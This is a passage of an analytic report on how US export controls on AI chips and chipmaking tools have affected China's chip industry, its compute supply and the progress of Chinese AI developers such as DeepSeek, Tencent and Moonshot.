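Two of McGuire's other claims have held up less well. He expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, when it planned to release the Ascend 960. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved up the training version of that chip by three quarters. McGuire also thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for better chips. But China also resisted the better H200, and its companies had bought none by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings.

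### How China might close the gap

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, though this matters less in a country with abundant electricity. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips. At that size, the chips cannot all exchange data at full speed, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Even if this works perfectly, Huawei is still limited by the number of chips produced. All the Ascend 950s made in 2026 would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs.

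CXMT's progress is a better reason to expect growth. It was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a total advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

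In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia produces today. China would still be far behind in relative terms, but it would have enough chips to run a very large number of AI agents.

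A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on SMIC's processors. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a machine that former ASML engineers reportedly built in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. If this is accurate, China has more of the necessary knowledge than many people assumed. But a factory needs machines that print wafers reliably all day, and China cannot build many of them from second-hand parts. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready until after 2030.

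In the meantime, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. According to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, the company is already mass-producing a phone chip this way and says it fits 53.5% more transistors in the same area. Much of the equipment for joining the layers is outside the export controls.

Stacking large AI processors is much harder than stacking phone chips, because both layers have to work and larger chips are more likely to have defects. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of the stacks of 800-square-millimetre processors would. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits of its own.

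### A high market share in a market short of chips

Chinese designers now sell most of the AI chips bought in China. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market research firm IDC counted about 2 million sold there in the first half of 2026. Nvidia sold 678,000 of them (34%) and Huawei 572,000 (28%). Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Most of these rivals are well behind Nvidia in quality. Alibaba compares its Zhenwu 810E to the restricted H20, and McGuire estimates that Cambricon's best chip of 2025 is 80% as powerful as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

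Chinese designers together had about 64% of China's AI chip market, up from 41% in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. The research firm TrendForce had forecast that they would hold about 50% of the high-end market in 2026. The bank UBS now expects their market share to reach 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise while the country's chip shortage grows, because market share leaves out the chips that companies wanted but couldn't get. Suppose Chinese companies want five million chips, domestic factories can make one million, and the companies can import another million. The domestic share is 50%, and the shortage is three million chips. If imports stop, the domestic share rises to 100%, but the shortage grows to four million.

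Something similar has happened in China. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips there than a year earlier, while Huawei sold at most 270,000 more. Other Chinese designers made up the rest of the shortfall, but total sales grew by only about 5%. These figures count chips, not computing power. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, claims that the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China but admits that Huawei cannot meet demand even there.

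Domestic production could still grow quickly. UBS expects Chinese designers to ship more than 10 million chips in 2030, up from about 1.65 million in 2025. For comparison, the research firm DIGITIMES expects worldwide shipments of 26 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

### What the controls changed

In 2014 and 2015, long before the controls, China adopted plans for domestic factories to supply 70% of the chips it used by 2025. The factories reached about 30%. CSIS estimates that the state has put $150 billion into the effort. The Cipher Brief, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, gives a similar sum, but for the whole period from 2014 to 2030. It is therefore hard to tell from the total whether spending rose in response to the controls.

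The clearest change was that Chinese chip factories bought more of their machines from Chinese toolmakers. Before the controls, these toolmakers had only about 10% to 15% of their home market despite years of subsidies, because factories preferred better foreign machines. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS argues that the controls persuaded factories to switch, which government pressure had failed to do, by making foreign suppliers look unreliable. A factory that might lose access to American machines has a good reason to try Chinese ones, even if they are worse.

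This is plausible, but comparing before and after cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effects of everything else that changed. Chinese machines also improved, and the government issued more directives. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS also thinks the toolmakers' gains were probably in equipment for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not cover. Fear of future restrictions may have contributed to those gains, but lower prices would have too.

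October 2022 is also a poor dividing line between China's efforts before and after American restrictions, because the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Some of China's effort before October 2022 was a response to those earlier restrictions. The effect of the 2022 controls can also be overstated. CSIS links a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 to them, although they were in place for less than three months of that year.

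The controls therefore probably sped up China's replacement of foreign products, but that doesn't mean they sped up its progress towards the best chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the limits on machines significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capability. With EUV machines and unlimited foreign HBM, Huawei could almost certainly make more and better chips.

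CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can slow Huawei and SMIC but not stop them. It mentions that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded more optimistic about domestic production when he met Xi in February 2025. However, Huawei depends on state support, so Ren had reason to sound confident.

### Why controls on machines and chips can work against each other

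Controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can make, but controls on finished chips give Huawei more customers and revenue, as Huang warns. Those customers' engineers also find faults in Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which better software attracts more users, who help improve it further.

Controls on chipmaking machines currently limit how much Huawei gains when Chinese buyers can't get foreign chips. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so another customer mostly adds to its backlog. The revenue will help more later, once it has paid for new factories and memory production. Blocking chip sales to China while selling it the machines would be the worst combination, because Huawei would have guaranteed customers and the means to supply them.

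The opposite policy, selling chips while restricting chipmaking machines, would do less to weaken Huawei now that the Chinese government limits chip imports itself. Huawei would keep much of its protected market even if the United States lifted every restriction on chips. Any chips China let in would also relieve its shortage. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would supply so much computing power that China could not make more in a year until 2028 or 2029. They would equal more than three times Huawei's output this year.

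Export controls on chipmaking machines have a similar side effect, because they push Chinese chip factories to buy from Chinese toolmakers. Chinese firms now supply 40% of the domestic market for tools used in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the steps in making a chip. The controls are most effective in another step, advanced lithography, where Chinese factories have no domestic machine to switch to.

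### What American suppliers lose

Nvidia's chip shipments in China fell by 44% in the year to the first half of 2026, but the company hardly needs those sales yet. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it can sell chips meant for China to other buyers. The lost Chinese sales will cost it revenue once supply catches up with demand elsewhere.

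DIGITIMES expects this to start in 2027. After the American rules of November 2026, its analyst Weng Shu-ting cut her forecast of Nvidia's shipments that year by 500,000 chips, lowering expected growth from 18.2% to 11.7%, 聯合新聞網 reports. At $40,000 a chip, that would be $20 billion in sales. The rules are only part of the reason, because Google and other large customers are also using more of their own chips.

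Weng estimates that Chinese demand accounts for 15% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad. Nvidia reports only 2.2% of its revenue from Chinese customers. If her estimate is right, strictly enforcing the existing rules could cost Nvidia far more than losing its legal sales to China.

Many American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still growing, but much less than they would have if Chinese factories were not redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines. Some of the lost orders may go to other foreign companies. For example, Epoch AI notes that the controls restrict the American company Lam Research, but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron, in selling machines that etch vertical connections through stacked chips.

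## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably delayed the best Chinese models by a few months. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because there is no way to observe how good those models would be if China had been able to buy any chips it wanted.

The gap between American and Chinese models cannot show whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because the gap also depends on how well Chinese developers copy American models. A developer with too few chips that copies well could be six months behind, and so could one with plenty of chips that copies badly. If the gap stays the same for years, the controls may be achieving nothing, or they may be slowing China as much as copying speeds it up.

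A change in the gap after a change in the rules would be better evidence. But Chinese companies stock up on chips before new rules take effect, and installing new chips and training models each take months. BIS has also changed the rules so often that the effects of one version overlap with those of the next.

The first version of the controls restricted very little. The Japan Times (2023) reported in May that they were having only minimal effects on Chinese technology companies. Industry experts expected the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, to take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and to double some costs. Models that Chinese companies trained on chips from that period are therefore poor evidence about the effects of the stricter rules that followed.

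The shortage also has causes other than American rules. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) equates that to the computing power of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. The United States then allowed such sales, but Chinese regulators held up most of the imports. Chinese developers also have less money than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Without any controls, China would have more compute than it has now, but probably still much less than the United States.

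### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most complete count. It adds up every source of compute and estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
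| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

This is half a million more than the 2.3 million total, which assumes rented chips are only a fifth of China's supply. Most of the difference comes from rented chips, the least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk simulated their number from guesses about the size of each known data centre and how much compute remains undiscovered.

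A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the compute China needs to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after they had finished, so the agreement is encouraging, but both methods are so uncertain that it could be luck. A reader suggested checking against a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

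Epoch AI counts about 20 million worldwide, which gives China a share of about 14%. The lower figures of about 5% and 10% leave out rented chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11%, measured by electricity use instead of computing power, and projects 15% by 2031. Measuring by electricity overstates China's share of computing power if its chips use more electricity than others for the same work.

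China's legal supply of AI chips has grown far more slowly than the compute of its American competitors. In the year after the first controls, Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s equal to about 155,000 H100s. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. After BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, China's legal purchases through the end of 2025 came to about 245,000 H100-equivalents, almost all from H20s. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's compute grew to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That was about 60% as much as all of China had, including the chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented.

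China's compute is also scattered. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 20 times the centre's current capacity.

In December 2025, McGuire reported that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. He cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending would stagnate and the ratio would rise to nine by 2027, and he blamed the lack of chips. The forecast of stagnation already looks wrong. Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan between July and September 2026, more than in all of 2025, and Alibaba's investment rose by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan. The ratio may not have narrowed, because American spending has grown too, but the lack of chips hasn't stopped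 Chinese companies from investing more.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese executives' statements about a chip shortage are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest. Executives can gain from exaggerating a shortage, because it excuses slow progress and helps justify raising money. They can also gain from denying one, because that reassures shareholders and pleases a government that calls the controls futile.

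DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has complained the most consistently. In 2024 he said that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

Liang went into more detail at a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it is genuine. In it, he says the main gap with the United States is in resources, not know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) adds that he thought the shortage lowered model quality, limited experiments and made it harder to keep the best staff.

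Liang's description of the problem is probably sincere. He was not speaking to American officials, and the leak seems to have been unwelcome, since DeepSeek stopped signing agreements for its next funding round soon afterwards. Still, an executive seeking investment has reason to say that his company lacks only chips.

DeepSeek is short of chips for the model that Liang would like to build, but much less so for matching its Chinese rivals. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and bought every chip it could find at a reasonable price. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports him saying that this was enough for models with on the order of ten billion parameters, presumably counting only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. When he complained that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips and could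 get only 16,000, he had in mind a model with about 800 billion active parameters, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, has 104 billion.

In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop its AI model, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent takes comfort from its huge stockpile of Nvidia chips*. He planned to save the best chips for training and run finished models on weaker ones. In 2025, however, Tencent said a chip shortage was limiting its cloud business, because it kept its AI chips for its own use instead of renting them out. Both statements may have been true, since a stockpile runs down and demand grew.

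Lau said that the remote-access rule of November 2026 set everyone in China back, and he told analysts that it would probably slow the development of Tencent's next model in the near term, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Companies rarely tell their shareholders that a product will be late, so this is among the best evidence that access to American chips still matters for training. Lau also expected the rule to speed up the Chinese chip industry.

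Alibaba, which launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, the same week, was more guarded. It said that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) believe that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which they used remotely. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use such distant chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data. The Carnegie researchers' assessment and Lau's warning both suggest that they can.

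### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The low cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model made many people doubt the controls. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or almost 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour.

That sum covers only the final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments or staff. If the final run made up about the same share of DeepSeek's compute spending as it did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the compute behind V3 cost about $25 million to $46 million. That is still cheap, but more than a small start-up could easily raise.

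DeepSeek bought its chips under the weakest version of the rules, when Nvidia's H800 was still legal to export to China. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that the company's success partly reflected failures in the early controls, and that better enforcement could still make them useful. DeepSeek's V3 shows that a skilled team could build an excellent model with chips only slightly worse than Nvidia's best, but it is little evidence of what the same team could do without such chips.

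The shortage became visible after DeepSeek released R1 and millions of people wanted to use it. DeepSeek had to restrict access to the API that let other companies' software use the model. AI Frontiers presumes that DeepSeek had too few chips to meet the demand. This was an early sign that the controls might limit the use of Chinese models more than their quality.

### DeepSeek V4 and the strongest models of 2026

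DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for part of the training. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that this may not mean much, because "training" covers several stages.

Huawei's chips are much better suited to post-training than to pre-training. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens, and thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, mostly consists of running the model many times and scoring its answers. Cunningham estimates that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Huawei chips for running a model, but eight to ten for pre-training.

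The traces of Blackwell chips that DePue found in V4's weights date from the beginning of pre-training. The combined evidence suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for the hardest stage and Huawei chips for some of the rest. Liang told investors he expected Huawei to deliver chips for training from the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That would fit with DeepSeek not yet having relied on Huawei chips for pre-training.

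Kimi K3 shows the same signs. So the best models from at least two of the leading Chinese developers probably depended on chips that the United States had tried to deny them.

Other developers have used Chinese chips for the whole process, or say they have. Brookings wrote in February 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5 relied entirely on them. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is better documented. The company says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan disclosed that each chip had less memory than an H800.

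A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check Meituan's claim:

*training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens*

LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips of this kind could do this in about 33 days, so the claim is plausible. But LongCat scores only about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. China can complete a very large training run on its own chips, but LongCat does not show that China can produce a frontier model that way.

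For Kimi K3, the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Meituan used. Cunningham, whose figure is slightly higher, calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the training run, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in five. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would need about five months. A developer could therefore train today's best Chinese models on Huawei chips, but every large run would take longer than on GB300s. The developer would also need chips for experiments, which can use four or more times as much compute as the final run.

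### Converting a chip deficit into months

If both countries' compute grows at the same steady rate, a deficit in compute corresponds to a fixed delay:

*delay in months = 12 × log(deficit) ÷ log(growth per year)*

Suppose that each year, spending on chips increases a developer's compute fivefold and better methods let it do three times as much with the same compute. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would reach the leader's present level in about 10 months. If methods did not improve, it would need about 17 months.

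| Deficit | 15-fold growth | 5-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 7-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 21 months | 36 months |

These growth rates are illustrative but plausible. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The last column uses Epoch AI's measure of the growth in computing power sold worldwide each year and assumes no improvement in methods.

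China's deficit in training compute is about 16-fold, which would put it 12 months behind even in the fastest case, but the actual gap is six to eight months. Copying probably explains much of the difference. For example, if distillation cuts the compute China needs to a third, a tenfold deficit is equivalent to a deficit of about 3.3-fold, and the delay in the fastest case falls from 10 months to five.

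Copying helps China much less with the number of agents it can run, because it still has to run them on its own chips. If China has a seventh of America's compute and its supply grows 2.5-fold a year, it will take about two years to reach the amount the United States has today. Better methods would let China run more agents on each chip, but they would also help the United States. If agents do much of the research by then, having too few would also slow China's work on its next model, and its models would fall further behind in quality.

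### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

After DeepSeek released R1, Brookings argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress. Chatham House makes a milder claim, that Chinese developers are adapting to hardware limits instead of suffering from them. It attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data.

Some of these adaptations clearly respond to the controls. DeepSeek redesigned how the chips used for V3 exchanged data, which Nvidia had slowed down in the H800. Meituan designed LongCat to need fewer calculations and found ways to divide the work among many weak chips.

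Such workarounds recover only part of what the developer lost. A laboratory with H100s would gain little from a method that compensates for the H800's slow links. Other methods, such as activating only a small part of a large model for each token, work on any chip, but American developers can read about these in DeepSeek's papers and apply them to far more chips.

Efficiency makes each chip more valuable, so it seems to add to compute rather than replace it. Chinese companies' purchases are a better test of this than their publications. If efficiency replaced compute, the most efficient developers would lose interest in more chips, but DeepSeek buys all it can get at a reasonable price. Tencent has also sharply increased its investment, and smugglers can charge well above the list price.

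It is also doubtful that scarcity caused most of the gains. American developers have plenty of reasons to save money too, and Amodei judged that V3's cost was roughly in line with the general fall in training costs. Scarcity may still have pushed Chinese engineers to look harder for savings. That could help their models gain a given ability sooner, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, even if they never catch up with the leader.

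### How long is the delay?

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it estimates | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Japan Times | Cost of using the H800 | Opinions of industry experts in 2023 | 10% to 30% longer for some tasks |
| AI Frontiers | Effect on model quality | Comparison of benchmark scores up to mid-2025 | No serious slowdown |
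| McGuire | Effect on China's supply of compute | Forecasts of chip production | Three million H200s would save China two to three years |
| Cunningham | Time to train a model like Kimi K3 | Operations needed and likely chip efficiency | 49 days on Huawei chips, five on Nvidia's |

McGuire's figure of two to three years is for the delay in chip production, not in model quality. The table of deficits shows that a large shortfall in compute can correspond to a delay of well under two years. AI Frontiers may be wrong to treat close benchmark scores as evidence that the controls had little effect on models, because scores would also be close if the controls had slowed China by six months and copying had made up for it.

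A rough calculation can estimate the effect of the controls alone. Before they began, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China would have had that same share of the world's AI compute today without the controls, instead of its current 10% to 14%, it would have about 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute as it does now. At the growth rates of 15-fold and fivefold a year, the controls would have set China back by between two and seven months.

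Nvidia's revenue in those years included chips for video games, and American companies might have outspent Chinese ones in the AI boom anyway. Both points would make the true delay shorter than the estimate. But the calculation also leaves out the chips China could have made at home. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, if it had been able to buy EUV machines. Counting those chips would make the delay longer, perhaps much longer in future years. The estimate also assumes that a rented or Chinese chip is as useful as its arithmetic speed suggests.

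An earlier ChinaTalk article estimated that remote access alone affected the lead by six months. By the same method, losing all rented chips would set China back only two to three months. The higher figure could still be right, because the rented chips include many of the best ones and the largest companies seem to use them for training. The November rule may provide a test. If the models that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance release in 2027 fall further behind, while those of developers that rely less on rented chips do not, rented chips will have mattered more than one would expect from their number.

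### Training, serving users and military use

The controls have most likely delayed **training** by a few months so far. They have made large runs slower and more expensive, and have forced the best developers to rely on smuggled or rented chips, but have not stopped any of these developers from producing competitive models. The effect could grow if enforcement improves before Huawei's chips do. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

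For **serving users**, the shortage was most visible in 2025, when DeepSeek restricted access and Tencent's cloud business ran short of chips. It may have since eased for ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's business customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He also estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion a day running mostly the smaller V4 model, or 3 to 5 trillion running the larger one. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could serve its models with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Mitchell was reassuring investors, but Cunningham's figures make his claim believable.

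Rationing is also weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it seems. Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so Chinese companies might have had to wait for chips even without the controls. Media reports suggest that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have stood idle in 2025, many of them in state-owned companies' badly run data centres. AI Frontiers suggests that the controls may have contributed to this by persuading officials that chips were worth buying for political reasons, but considers the evidence for this weak.

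The controls have had a clearer effect on Chinese computing services abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Malaysia announced a deal for 3,000 Huawei chips and then retracted it. Foreigners can still run China's open-weight models on American chips, so the controls limit Chinese cloud companies more than the spread of Chinese AI.

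At the rates in the earlier example, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could run 56 million agents if China used them for nothing else, slightly more than the 50 million geniuses in Amodei's imagined country. A frontier model would need more compute per agent, and China could not stop all its other uses of AI. But the controls have left China with enough compute to run a very large number of agents, even if the rest of the world could run about six times as many.

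There is hardly any public evidence that the controls have delayed China's **military use** of AI. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) links China's data-centre programme to its military modernisation, and counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. This is evidence of what the state wants compute for, but not of how much the military uses or what the military lacks. Since adapting an open-weight model takes few chips, the controls could plausibly limit only the most demanding military projects, such as training a frontier model in secret or running millions of agents for cyber operations.

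The Cold War offers a loose comparison. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the Western allies' joint export controls delayed their adversaries' technological development but did not stop them from acquiring the technology. Those controls lasted for decades, however, and a delay of a few months in AI would matter only if it came at the right time.
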